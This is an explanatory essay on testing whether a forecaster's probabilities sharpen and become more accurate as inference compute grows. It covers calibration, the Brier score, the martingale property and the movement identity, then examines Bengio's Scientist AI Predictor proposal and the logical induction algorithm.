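# Testing whether a forecaster's probabilities sharpen as inference compute grows

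## What the test measures and what its results can look like

Probabilistic forecasting means answering a question with a probability instead of yes or no. The forecaster can be a person, a statistical program or a large language model. A hedged probability, meaning one well away from 0 and 1, does not by itself show where the forecaster's doubt comes from. For example, 50% is a sensible answer to whether a fair coin will land heads tomorrow. The same answer is sensible for whether a certain 20-digit number is prime, given only that no prime below 400,000 divides it, because roughly half of the 20-digit numbers that pass that check are prime.

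The usual check on a forecaster is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements given 70% turn out true. But calibration cannot distinguish chance from a calculation the forecaster hasn't done. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% probability of heads to each of a thousand coin tosses, and a 50% probability of being prime to each of a thousand 20-digit numbers, drawn from a set in which half are prime. About five hundred of each will turn out true. Extra computation might distinguish the two cases. A laptop can determine whether a 20-digit number is prime in well under a second, and the probability then goes to 0 or 1, but no amount of calculation changes the probability of heads. The test is to give the forecaster more inference compute, the computation spent on answering a question after training has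 ended, and check whether its probabilities sharpen, meaning they move toward 0 or 1, and whether they also become more accurate.

The doubt about the coin is empirical uncertainty, which would remain after unlimited thought about the available evidence. The doubt about the number is computational uncertainty, which more thought about the same evidence would remove. In logic and mathematics, computational uncertainty is commonly called logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs, a definition that applies well beyond mathematics. The paper describes an agent that knows the true physics of its world and the initial conditions, but can work out what follows only very approximately.

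Most forecasting questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses a fair die to illustrate the kind that no forecaster can remove, since the right probability of a six is one in six however long the forecaster thinks. Whether a government will fall before June is partly like the die, but also partly like the 20-digit number, because a forecaster may have the seat counts, the polls and the rules for a confidence vote without having worked out what they jointly imply.

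### Breadth, depth and evidence

A forecaster can use extra compute for breadth, by making more independent attempts at the same question and then averaging them or taking a vote. It can also use it for depth, through a longer chain of reasoning or calculation in which each step builds on the last. Writers on language models call these parallel and sequential scaling, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) distinguishes them by whether later computations depend on earlier ones. It describes a simple method for each. To add depth, the software blocks the marker that would end the model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait", up to six times. The method for breadth has the model answer the same question 64 times and takes the majority answer.

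More steps do not necessarily add useful depth. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that sequential methods commonly fall into "attractors", where the model repeats earlier answers instead of exploring new ones. It also reports finding no earlier work showing that off-the-shelf models give better answers with sequential methods than with independent attempts.

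Increasing breadth or depth holds the evidence fixed. Searching for more information also uses compute, but it adds evidence, which confounds the comparison. If a probability sharpens after ten more web searches, the reason may be that the forecaster found a news story. The label "sequential scaling" can obscure this difference. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), for example, applies it to runs in which a model makes more calls to a search tool.

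Access to evidence through search can have a very large effect on results. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to guess how much confidence the UN climate panel's scientists had placed in statements from its reports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right confidence label 48.7% of the time by reasoning alone and 89.3% of the time with search. The panel prints those labels in its public reports, so a search can turn up the answer itself. Anyone who raised the reasoning budget and the number of searches together would wrongly attribute the gain from search to reasoning.

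### One fixed statement

The test must track the probability of the same statement as compute grows. Many studies of language models instead record a model's confidence that its own answer is right, which refers to a different statement whenever the answer changes. Suppose a model first picks candidate A to win a two-way election, with 60% confidence, and after longer reasoning picks candidate B with 80%. Its confidence in its answer has risen by 20 points, but its probability that A will win has fallen by 40 points, from 60% to 20%.

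In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's confidence before it reasons, which can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, from its confidence afterwards, which concerns one particular answer. They therefore train the early estimate against the share of correct answers over many attempts, and the late estimate against the correctness of the single attempt. Comparing the two estimates is informative, but it does not show how a single belief changes over time.

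Average confidence can also mislead on yes-or-no questions. Confidence in the favoured answer is the larger of p and 1−p, so it never drops below 50%, and on average it rises with learning even in an ideal reasoner. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% on every question, then moves to 90% on half of them and 10% on the other half. It now has 90% confidence in its favoured answer to every question, although the probabilities it gives the statements still average 50%.

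### The Brier score

The standard measure of accuracy comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brier added up the squared differences for both classes, rain and no rain, so the original score runs from 0 to 2. The version now common for yes-or-no questions counts one class and runs from 0 to 1.

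For a calibrated forecaster the expected score has a simple form. A statement given probability p is true with frequency p, and the squared error is then (1−p)². With frequency 1−p it is false, and the squared error is p². The average is

p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p).

A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score over many statements is therefore the mean of p(1−p), which we can compute before any outcome is known. The value of p(1−p) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.21 at 0.7, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0 at certainty. In Brier's own example, rain fell on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the original scale and half that on the modern scale, 0.21, which equals 0.3 × 0.7. The actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19 on the original scale, or 0.095 on the modern one.

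The constant 30% forecast is perfectly calibrated on those ten occasions but doesn't identify which of them will be wet. Finlay and colleagues warn that a language model can similarly look well calibrated by stating its average accuracy on every question, even though this doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Both forecasts lack sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, treat sharpness as a property of the forecasts only and calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. They argue that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration.

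If forecasts sharpen enough to lower the mean of p(1−p) and stay calibrated, the expected Brier score falls by exactly the same amount, so sharpening that preserves calibration must improve accuracy. Sharpening without calibration can reduce accuracy. Brier wrote that anyone who hopes to beat the score with unjustified zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". Less extreme overconfidence also worsens the score. If a forecaster raises all its 50% forecasts to 90% and those events still happen half the time, its squared error is 0.01 for half of them and 0.81 for the other half, which raises its average Brier score from 0.25 to 0.41.

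### The martingale property and the movement identity

Calibration also limits how probabilities may change as a forecaster thinks longer. If a forecaster expects its probability to be higher after another hour of thought, it should raise it now. The average of its later probabilities, given the present one, should therefore equal the present one. This is called the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) restates it as the rule that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update, and tests whether language models follow it by regressing each change on the starting probability.

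The textbook result applies to a Bayesian reasoner, which starts from a prior and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it would never change a probability by thinking alone. For a forecaster that does learn from calculation, the property needs other support. Formal theories of logical uncertainty offer some support, and so does a simple argument from calibration. If the forecaster's early probabilities were calibrated, 70% of the statements it gave a probability of 0.7 are true. If its later probabilities are calibrated within that same group, their average must match the share that is true, which is still 70%.

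If further computation settles these statements, about 70% of their probabilities should end near 1 and about 30% near 0. A forecaster that moves all of them to 1 has sharpened as far as possible but is wrong on about 30% of the statements. If the computation moves each probability only to 0.9 or 0.1, the expected shares are 75% at 0.9 and 25% at 0.1, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, drew a further consequence. Measure movement by the squared change in probability, and uncertainty by p(1−p). Let p be the present probability and q the later one, and write E for the average over the ways the later one might turn out, so that E[q] = p. Then the expected movement is

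E[(q−p)²] = E[q²] − p²,

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

p(1−p) − E[q(1−q)] = E[q²] − p².

The two are equal. Over several steps one adds up the squared changes, and the equality still holds.

Suppose a forecaster moves from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. The movement is the squared change, 0.4² = 0.16, and uncertainty, p(1−p), falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.09. If the forecaster instead goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5, the movement totals 0.32 and the reduction in uncertainty is 0. A single path like this proves little, because a calibrated forecaster's movement and reduction are equal only on average. From 0.9, for example, a calibrated forecaster may fall back to 0.5 one time in five if it rises to 1 the other four times, and movement and reduction on that step then both average 0.04. But a forecaster that swings out and back on most questions is revising its probabilities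 without learning anything.

In the simple settings that Augenblick and Rabin analyse, overreaction to new signals produces more movement than reduction in uncertainty, and underreaction produces less. In forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than three thousand people, they found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty warranted. In sports prices from the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

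The identity can't detect an unjustified step that starts at 0.5. For a single step from p to q, movement minus reduction is (2p−1)(p−q), which is zero for any q when p is 0.5. The forecaster that pushed every coin toss to 90% would therefore pass, with movement and reduction both equal to 0.16, although checking its forecasts against the outcomes would immediately expose the error.

### Noise between separate runs

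The argument so far assumes one continuing line of thought, which experiments on language models often lack. The researcher runs the model at a low budget, then starts it afresh at a higher one, so the longer run doesn't build on the shorter. Even two runs at the same budget will differ. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting agent five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation of the agent's probability for a question averaged 0.041 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The agent searches the web, so some of this spread may reflect different evidence.

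This kind of noise adds movement without adding knowledge. Augenblick and Rabin show that if each recorded probability equals the underlying one plus an independent error with variance σ², movement exceeds reduction by an average of 2σ² per step, even for a perfectly rational forecaster. A standard deviation of 0.041 gives an excess of about 0.0034. That is much less than the 0.21 of movement expected when statements at 0.7 go to 0 or 1, but more than the 0.0025 produced by a real shift of five percentage points.

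In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the size of the bias on a simulated agent that updates perfectly. With noise in the recorded beliefs, the agent's excess movement was 0.024, where the formula predicts 0.025. After a correction, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The regression He and colleagues used has a similar bias, because a reading that is too high by chance tends to drop on the next run, which looks like overreaction.

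The bias depends on the noise in the lower-budget reading, so repeat runs help most at that budget. Averaging ten runs cuts the bias to a tenth, but the average is a broader forecast than a single run produces.

### Three shapes of result

Imagine 100 statements that all start at 0.7, of which 70 are true. More compute could leave them in any of the following states.

| Result | Later probabilities | Mean squared movement | Fall in mean p(1−p) | Brier score (0.21 at the start) |
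|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper and more accurate | 75 at 0.9 and 25 at 0.1, calibrated | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Flat | All still at 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Changed without gain: all rise | All at 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Changed without gain: random scatter | Half at 0.8 and half at 0.6, unrelated to the truth | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

When a forecaster's probabilities become sharper and more accurate with more compute on the same evidence, the extra compute has removed some computational uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that remains when the forecaster hasn't finished working out what the evidence implied.

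A flat response means that the probabilities do not change systematically as compute rises. This is correct for a question about a fair die, but a forecaster that spends the extra compute repeating itself produces the same curve. Accuracy can level off similarly. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes the return from additional reasoning as flattening on questions that depend on factual knowledge, where a model may lack the fact.

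Changes that don't make the probabilities more informative are harder to detect without outcomes. If every statement's probability rises to 0.9, the average is no longer 0.7 and the martingale property fails, so the problem is detectable from the probabilities alone. The random scatter keeps the average at 0.7 and satisfies the movement identity exactly. Only its slightly worse Brier score, which requires outcomes to compute, shows that the changes carried no information.

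*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that deeper reasoning made models more confident in their own answers without a matching gain in accuracy. From the low to the high reasoning setting, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Anthropic's Claude. However, part of that analysis covers only questions that the models got wrong at every depth, where any rise in confidence has to count as a loss.

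## What the Scientist AI proposal predicts about more computation

Judging whether a flat curve is a good result requires knowing where the probability should end up, which nobody has specified for most forecasters. The Scientist AI proposal, from a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does specify it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It could be used to estimate how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm, so that software could block the action if the risk is too high. The team expects the system's probabilities to approach a mathematically defined target as computation grows. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes that expectation in definitions, assumptions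 and propositions.

### The Predictor and its target

The central component is the Predictor, Q, which takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Statements can be in ordinary language, mathematics or code, but each must be either true or false, which excludes "Hello!". *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account by LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, gives the example "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", with an output of 0.05.

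Training pushes Q toward a Bayesian posterior, P_n, which follows by Bayes' rule from a prior P_0 and a dataset D_n of n observations:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

The prior covers theories of how the world works and favours short ones. In the 2025 version, a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. A prediction is the average of the probabilities the theories give, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Suppose only two theories of Montreal's winter weather fit the data. One has a weight of 0.75 and gives a 10% chance of rain, and the other has a weight of 0.25 and gives a 90% chance. The prediction is then P_n(rain) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3.

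The prior and the data determine this number completely. Computing it is usually infeasible because a realistic prior contains too many theories, each with too many unobserved facts, for any computer to sum over. Q can only approximate the sum, so it has computational uncertainty, a term Bengio and colleagues also used in 2025.

With a bad prior or too little data, P_n may be a poor forecast, and extra computation would then bring Q closer to that poor forecast. Q's Brier score against outcomes could therefore stay flat or get worse even while Q converges to P_n as the theory predicts.

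### Direct and averaged answers

The Predictor can answer a question directly from the neural network or by averaging several answers. For the averaged answer, a trained model called the Explainer proposes latent statements, which bear on the question but whose truth the data do not record. Q assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages Q's answers to the original question over several sampled sets of them. Bengio and colleagues liken the two routes to the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They describe the Explainer as a way to make computation more efficient, not as an independent source of truth.

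Their example of a latent statement is a proof sketch, which may justify more confidence in a conjecture than the network's direct answer. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose Q directly gives a conjecture 0.6. The Explainer then proposes a sketch that rests on one doubtful lemma. Q gives the lemma 0.95, the conjecture 0.98 if the lemma holds, and the conjecture 0.30 if it fails. The averaged answer is

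0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.95.

If Q had given the lemma only 0.5, the averaged answer would have been 0.64, and the sketch would hardly have helped.

This calculation uses the law of total probability, which any coherent set of probabilities obeys. If Q matched P_n exactly, the direct and averaged answers would be identical. A gap between them shows that some of Q's probabilities are wrong, though not which ones. In the example, moving from 0.6 to 0.95 corrects an error only if Q's probability for the lemma was more accurate than its direct probability for the conjecture.

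The sharpening in this example comes from finding a useful lemma. Drawing more samples reduces noise. A single draw would give 0.98 if the lemma came out true and 0.30 if it came out false, and averaging many draws brings the answer to 0.95. This averaging does not correct any error in the probabilities that Q assigned to the lemma and to the conjecture given the lemma.

### Training compute and run-time compute

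The convergence results concern training compute. They rest on the assumption that, as training continues, both the error tolerance δ_t at training step t and the share of queries met in use on which Q differs from P_n by more than δ_t shrink to zero. Bengio and colleagues support this assumption by requiring the training objective to have P_n as its only minimum, but they do not prove that a real training run would reach that minimum.

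The Scientist AI proposal uses the assumption to derive a property called epistemic caution. A Predictor fails at level ρ on a query if its answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from that same end. With ρ = 0.1, answering 97% when the posterior is 85% counts as a failure. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if the share of failures goes to zero for every ρ as training compute grows. This follows directly from the assumption, because every failure involves an error larger than ρ/2 and the assumption already makes such errors vanishingly rare.

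Epistemic caution does not require probabilities to sharpen as compute grows. A Predictor that answered 50% to everything would always satisfy this condition, because its answers would never be close to 0 or 1. Only the convergence assumption rules out such a Predictor.

Another proposition covers observable statements that the data settle. In it, Q serves as a classifier that returns "true" when the probability is near 1, "false" when it is near 0 and "unknown" in between. According to the proposition, the classifier's behaviour can approach that of the ideal posterior with enough data and computation. Because the data grow along with the computation, this result is a less direct guide to what more computation alone should do.

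The convergence assumption holds the data fixed, so more training compute in this proposal resembles more thinking about the same evidence. A larger training run for an ordinary language model usually adds more text, which is new evidence. In the 2025 design, the network that answers questions can instead train on examples generated from the system's own theories, so its training can grow without new observations.

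The claims about run-time compute are weaker. Bengio and colleagues write that averaging with the Explainer can improve predictions and reduces approximation error, but they state no theorem about how the error falls as the number of samples or latent statements grows. If predictions did not improve with more averaging at run time, that would therefore count against the Explainer's usefulness but not against the convergence assumption. An experimenter would need to plot one curve for the direct answers of successive checkpoints from a single training run on fixed data, and another for a single finished Predictor as its averaging budget rises.

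### Where each kind of statement should end up

The proposal predicts sharpening only for deducible statements, which it defines as those to which the evidence gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. For example, whether a certain 20-digit number is prime is deducible from the axioms of arithmetic. With enough computation, Q should approach 0 or 1 on such statements. Establishing that a statement is deducible can itself take a lot of computation, and the proposal does not assume that Q can identify deducible statements, so an intermediate probability is legitimate when the compute budget is low.

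Most statements are undetermined, and for these, Q should approach P_n. If P_n(rain) is 0.3, a forecast that starts at 0.5 should fall and one that starts at 0.1 should rise. The rising forecast becomes less extreme, which also counts as a success because the forecast is now closer to P_n.

A further kind of statement is about the posterior, such as "P_n(rain) is below 0.4". The prior and the data fix P_n(rain), so this is a determinate mathematical claim even though the rain is uncertain. Q should therefore approach 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Bengio and colleagues extend this to matters nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions, because the posterior for an intention is just as determinate. They exclude only the case in which P_n exactly equals the threshold.

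### A rain forecast and a statement about it

This example uses the two weather theories again and assumes that most of the work lies in calculating how well each one fits the records. With little compute, the Predictor can only roughly estimate the weights, so its estimate of P_n(rain) is rough too. The example also assumes that the Predictor's belief about P_n(rain) follows a bell curve centred on its current forecast, with a standard deviation that halves with each tenfold increase in compute. The forecasts in the table are invented, and the last column is calculated from the bell curve.

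| Relative compute | Forecast Q(rain) | Spread of belief about P_n(rain) | Q("P_n(rain) is below 0.4") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.025 | over 0.99 |

The rain forecast's uncertainty, p(1−p), falls only from 0.25 to 0.21, while the uncertainty of the statement about the posterior falls from 0.24 to less than 0.01.

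If the rain forecast levels off near 0.3, an experimenter can't tell from that alone whether the Predictor has finished the calculation or is repeating an earlier answer. To help distinguish these cases, the experimenter can check the probability the Predictor gives to the statement that the posterior P_n(rain) is below 0.4. If the Predictor has finished, this probability should be near 0 or 1. If it stays at 0.66 while compute rises a hundredfold, the Predictor still has computational uncertainty that the extra compute isn't removing.

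The pair also shows how much of the doubt is computational. Write P for the unknown value of P_n(rain), and let p be the current forecast, which for a coherent Predictor equals the average of its belief about P. Then

p(1−p) = E[P(1−P)] + Var(P).

Under the Predictor's current probabilities, the first term on the right is the expected uncertainty after unlimited computation, and the variance is the expected reduction. In the first row of the table, 0.2475 = 0.2075 + 0.04, so about 16% of the uncertainty is computational. An experimenter could ask the Predictor about several thresholds (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on) to recover its full probability distribution for P, and then calculate the variance.

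This yields a prediction about movement that can be tested without knowing how the questions resolve. For a coherent Predictor whose belief about P is calibrated, the average squared change in the forecast between two budgets should equal the average fall in variance between them. The variance falls from 0.04 in the first row to 0.01 in the second, so the expected squared change is 0.03. The actual squared change is 0.09² ≈ 0.008, which is unremarkable for a single question. But if the average over several hundred questions were well above the predicted amount, after allowing for noise between runs, it would show that the Predictor understates its computational uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues do not propose this check, but it follows from their definitions and the movement identity.

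Even with this pair, a Predictor could become sure that P_n(rain) is below 0.4 without calculating anything, and that day's weather would not reveal the mistake, since a 30% chance of rain is compatible with either outcome. The test therefore requires knowing P_n independently, which in practice means using small artificial problems whose posterior a computer can calculate exactly. The result also depends on the threshold, because a statement with a threshold of 0.95 is easy to judge from the start, while the Predictor may never become sure either way if the threshold is exactly 0.3.

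The pair would also help with an ambiguity in the 2025 proposal, in which Bengio and colleagues suggested training the run-time search to look for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in the predicted probabilities. On one reading, the search narrows the spread of belief about P_n(rain), as the theory requires. On another, it selects explanations that push the rain forecast itself toward 0 or 1. It might then select "a warm front arrives on 31 December", which makes rain likely, and leave out the possibility that no front arrives. The method itself would then sharpen forecasts, even for coin tosses. In the 2026 design, Q has to supply the probability of each proposed statement, so a properly weighted average includes the case without the front. If the weighting failed, the rain forecast would drift away from 0.3 as the budget grew.

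### What a finite budget can test

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees establish little at any particular compute budget. The classifier's error rate need not fall steadily, so a temporary rise would not contradict them. The guarantee also holds only on average over the queries the system meets in use. A Predictor with finite training may remain badly overconfident on rare queries, so searching for its worst answers would not test the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

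No finite experiment can refute the convergence claim, taken literally. The assumption is that the tolerance δ_t goes to zero, but it doesn't specify how fast, so a curve that stays flat over a thousandfold increase in compute could still bend later. Logical induction, a theory of probabilities for mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, has the same weakness because its convergence also comes without a usable rate.

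The Scientist AI proposal answers the objection that exact inference is intractable by arguing that asymptotic guarantees are standard in learning theory and that users can handle the remaining error with margins and abstention. To decide that P_n(rain) is below 0.4, a user requires Q(rain) to be below 0.4 − δ, where δ bounds the likely error. If δ is twice the spread in the table, the cut-off is 0 in the first row, 0.20 in the second, 0.30 in the third and 0.35 in the fourth. Only the last forecast, 0.30, falls below its cut-off, so the system should decline to decide at the three smaller budgets.

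This is a sensible way to use an imperfect Predictor, but it does not fully solve the testing problem, because setting the margin requires a value for δ and the 2026 paper gives no method for estimating it. The 2025 paper points to existing techniques for putting confidence intervals around a trained network's predictions, but does not show that they would work here.

The claim would be testable with finite compute if the developers stated a margin of error. For example, if they said that Q is within 0.05 of P_n on 99% of a defined class of queries, others could count the exceptions on artificial problems with known posteriors. The testers would also have to record how often the system abstained, since a system that always abstains makes no errors.

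### Experiments so far

As of 25 November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no experiment with a trained Scientist AI Predictor. The experiments it described tested whether existing language models detect when researchers mask their internal activations or add noise to them. LawZero acknowledges that the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuning an existing language model with their objective as one possible source of evidence. The training data would separate established facts from records of who said what.

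The closest outside test, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), measured the gap between direct and averaged answers. Potash gave seven current language models short sets of records, such as the inspection log of a faulty machine. In separate calls, each model estimated the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause. Potash then compared the direct answer with the average over causes. None of the models had been through Scientist AI training, and Potash chose the latent variables, so the study did not test an Explainer. However, every question had an exactly known answer, which a test using statements about the posterior would also need.

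The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers that differed from their own averages by a mean of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Other models had much larger gaps, mainly on questions with verbal evidence or several linked claims. Within every model, direct answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors. A large gap might therefore be a warning sign of error when the true posterior is unknown.

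Averaging over causes did not reliably improve accuracy. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer and average disagreed strongly, the average was closer to the truth 64% of the time. On such questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did better with direct answers. Haiku's mean error in log-odds was 0.89 for direct answers and 1.41 for averages, and DeepSeek's was 0.75 and 1.09. DeepSeek's averages were wrong mainly because it misjudged how probable the causes were. These figures rest on only 16 to 32 strong disagreements per model, but they are evidence against assuming that run-time averaging reduces error in a model without the special training.

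Potash also found no sign that longer reasoning makes the two routes agree. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. Models differ in many other ways, so the comparison within each model is more informative. When a model reasoned for longer on one wording of a question than on another, the gap between the two routes was not reliably smaller. But each model's reasoning setting stayed the same, so the variation in length was incidental, and the effect of deliberately raising the budget remains untested.

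## Logical induction: probabilities for facts not yet computed

The Scientist AI proposal defines where a probability should end up, but not how it should behave while the calculation is unfinished. The statistician I. J. Good called a probability in that state a dynamic probability, meaning one that changes through thought or calculation alone, and applied the idea to computer chess in a 1977 essay. Both players see the whole board, and the rules determine whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. A player who gives White a 60% chance of having a forced win is therefore unsure only about the result of a calculation. If a deeper search finds a forced mate for White, the probability goes to 1 although no piece has moved.

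Ordinary probability theory does not allow a probability to change through computation alone. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show why with the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the statement is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so in the logician's sense "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability make a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything. Garrabrant and colleagues replace coherence with a weaker requirement and give an algorithm that meets it. In their model, the evidence is a fixed set of axioms and compute grows every day, so it is a theoretical version of the test.

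### Prices, theorems and traders

On each day n, the algorithm gives every sentence of a formal language a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a probability of 60%. A slow theorem prover runs alongside. By day n, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. These theorems add no outside evidence, because all follow from the same axioms.

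The traders are programs that read the price history and place orders. In one example from the paper, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net outlay of $2.47. Traders must be efficient, meaning that their running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. A trader can profit without determining which sentences are true. If the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 80 cents, it can buy one share of each and be certain of receiving $1.

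To value a trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of true and false that is logically compatible with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings never drops below some fixed floor under any of these assignments, but can grow without limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market, and any sequence of prices that meets it is called a logical inductor.

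Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the theorem prover lists it on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by the end of day 9, and the theorems listed so far don't rule out losing all of it. From day 10 every share is certain to pay $1, so the trader is $50 ahead on day 100 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. It never risked more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so this market fails the criterion.

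### How the algorithm sets the prices

Each day the algorithm goes through four steps.

1. It runs the first n traders from a list that pairs every possible program with every possible polynomial time limit. A program that overruns its limit places no order that day.
2. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a set budget. It does this separately for budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.
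3. It adds all these orders together into one combined trader. The weights halve with each place down the list and with each extra dollar of budget, which keeps the combined trader's possible loss to $2.
4. It searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Such prices exist because the rules require orders to change continuously with the price. Suppose that at price p one trader buys 0.7 − p shares of a sentence and another buys 0.3 − p, with negative numbers meaning sales. If the first trader has three times the weight of the second, their orders cancel at p = 0.6, the weighted average of 0.7 and 0.3. Without continuity, there might be no such price. For example, a sentence could state that its own price today is below 0.5, and a trader could buy it below 0.5 and sell it otherwise. That trader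 would then be buying or selling at every price.

The combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar over all days. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and its losses from the other traders' orders are limited. Since the combined trader cannot exploit the market, no efficient trader can.

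### What happens to the prices

Every price converges. If a price fell below 40% and rose above 60% infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 20 cents per cycle. The criterion therefore rules out endless swings between the same two levels, but it allows any finite number of them. The limit is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.

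Convergence alone is a weak property, because a program that gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, and then 1, also converges to 1 on every theorem. Provability induction is a stronger result. If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems, the probability that a logical inductor gives the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are too long to have been found by then.

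For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes ever longer to run as its input n grows, and the axioms can't prove that every output is one of these three. A logical inductor learns to give nearly 100% to "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, possibly long before anyone could finish running the program. If the output is otherwise unpredictable, its probabilities for the three separate values stay hedged and add up to about 1. A forecaster may therefore give a sharp probability because it has learned a pattern from earlier cases, without having completed the calculation.

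Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version of the martingale property. For sentences that a program can list efficiently, the gap between a sentence's price on day n and the inductor's day-n expectation of its price on a chosen later day shrinks to zero as n grows. This extends the property to probabilities that change through calculation, but it doesn't bound the gap on any particular early day.

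The digits of π show what should happen when there is no pattern to learn. In the common version of the fast-growing Ackermann function, Ack(1,1) is 3, Ack(2,2) is 7 and Ack(3,3) is 61, but Ack(4,4) has too many digits to write out. For each positive integer n, one can state that the decimal digit of π at position Ack(n,n) is a 7. The first three statements are false, because the digits are 1, 6 and 5. Each later statement is either true or false, but no computer could determine which by known methods.

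If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 10%. If these prices stayed near 5 cents, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying shares that pay 10 cents on average, and if they stayed near 15 cents, it could profit by selling. The trader limits its risk by holding only about one unsettled share at a time, which slows its gains but doesn't stop them. Each statement's price stays near 10% for a very long time and eventually goes to 0 or 1. If one in ten rises by 0.9 and the rest fall by 0.1, the average squared movement is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. That equals the initial uncertainty, 0.1 × 0.9, as the movement identity requires.

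### Sentences that the axioms leave open

The prices of independent sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute, converge to values strictly between 0 and 1. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect infinitely many shares for at most $1 in total. Because the theorem prover never refutes the sentence, there is always a permitted assignment in which every share pays, so the possible value of the holdings has no upper limit. That would be exploitation, so the price can't go to 0. A similar argument with a trader that sells shows that it can't go to 1.

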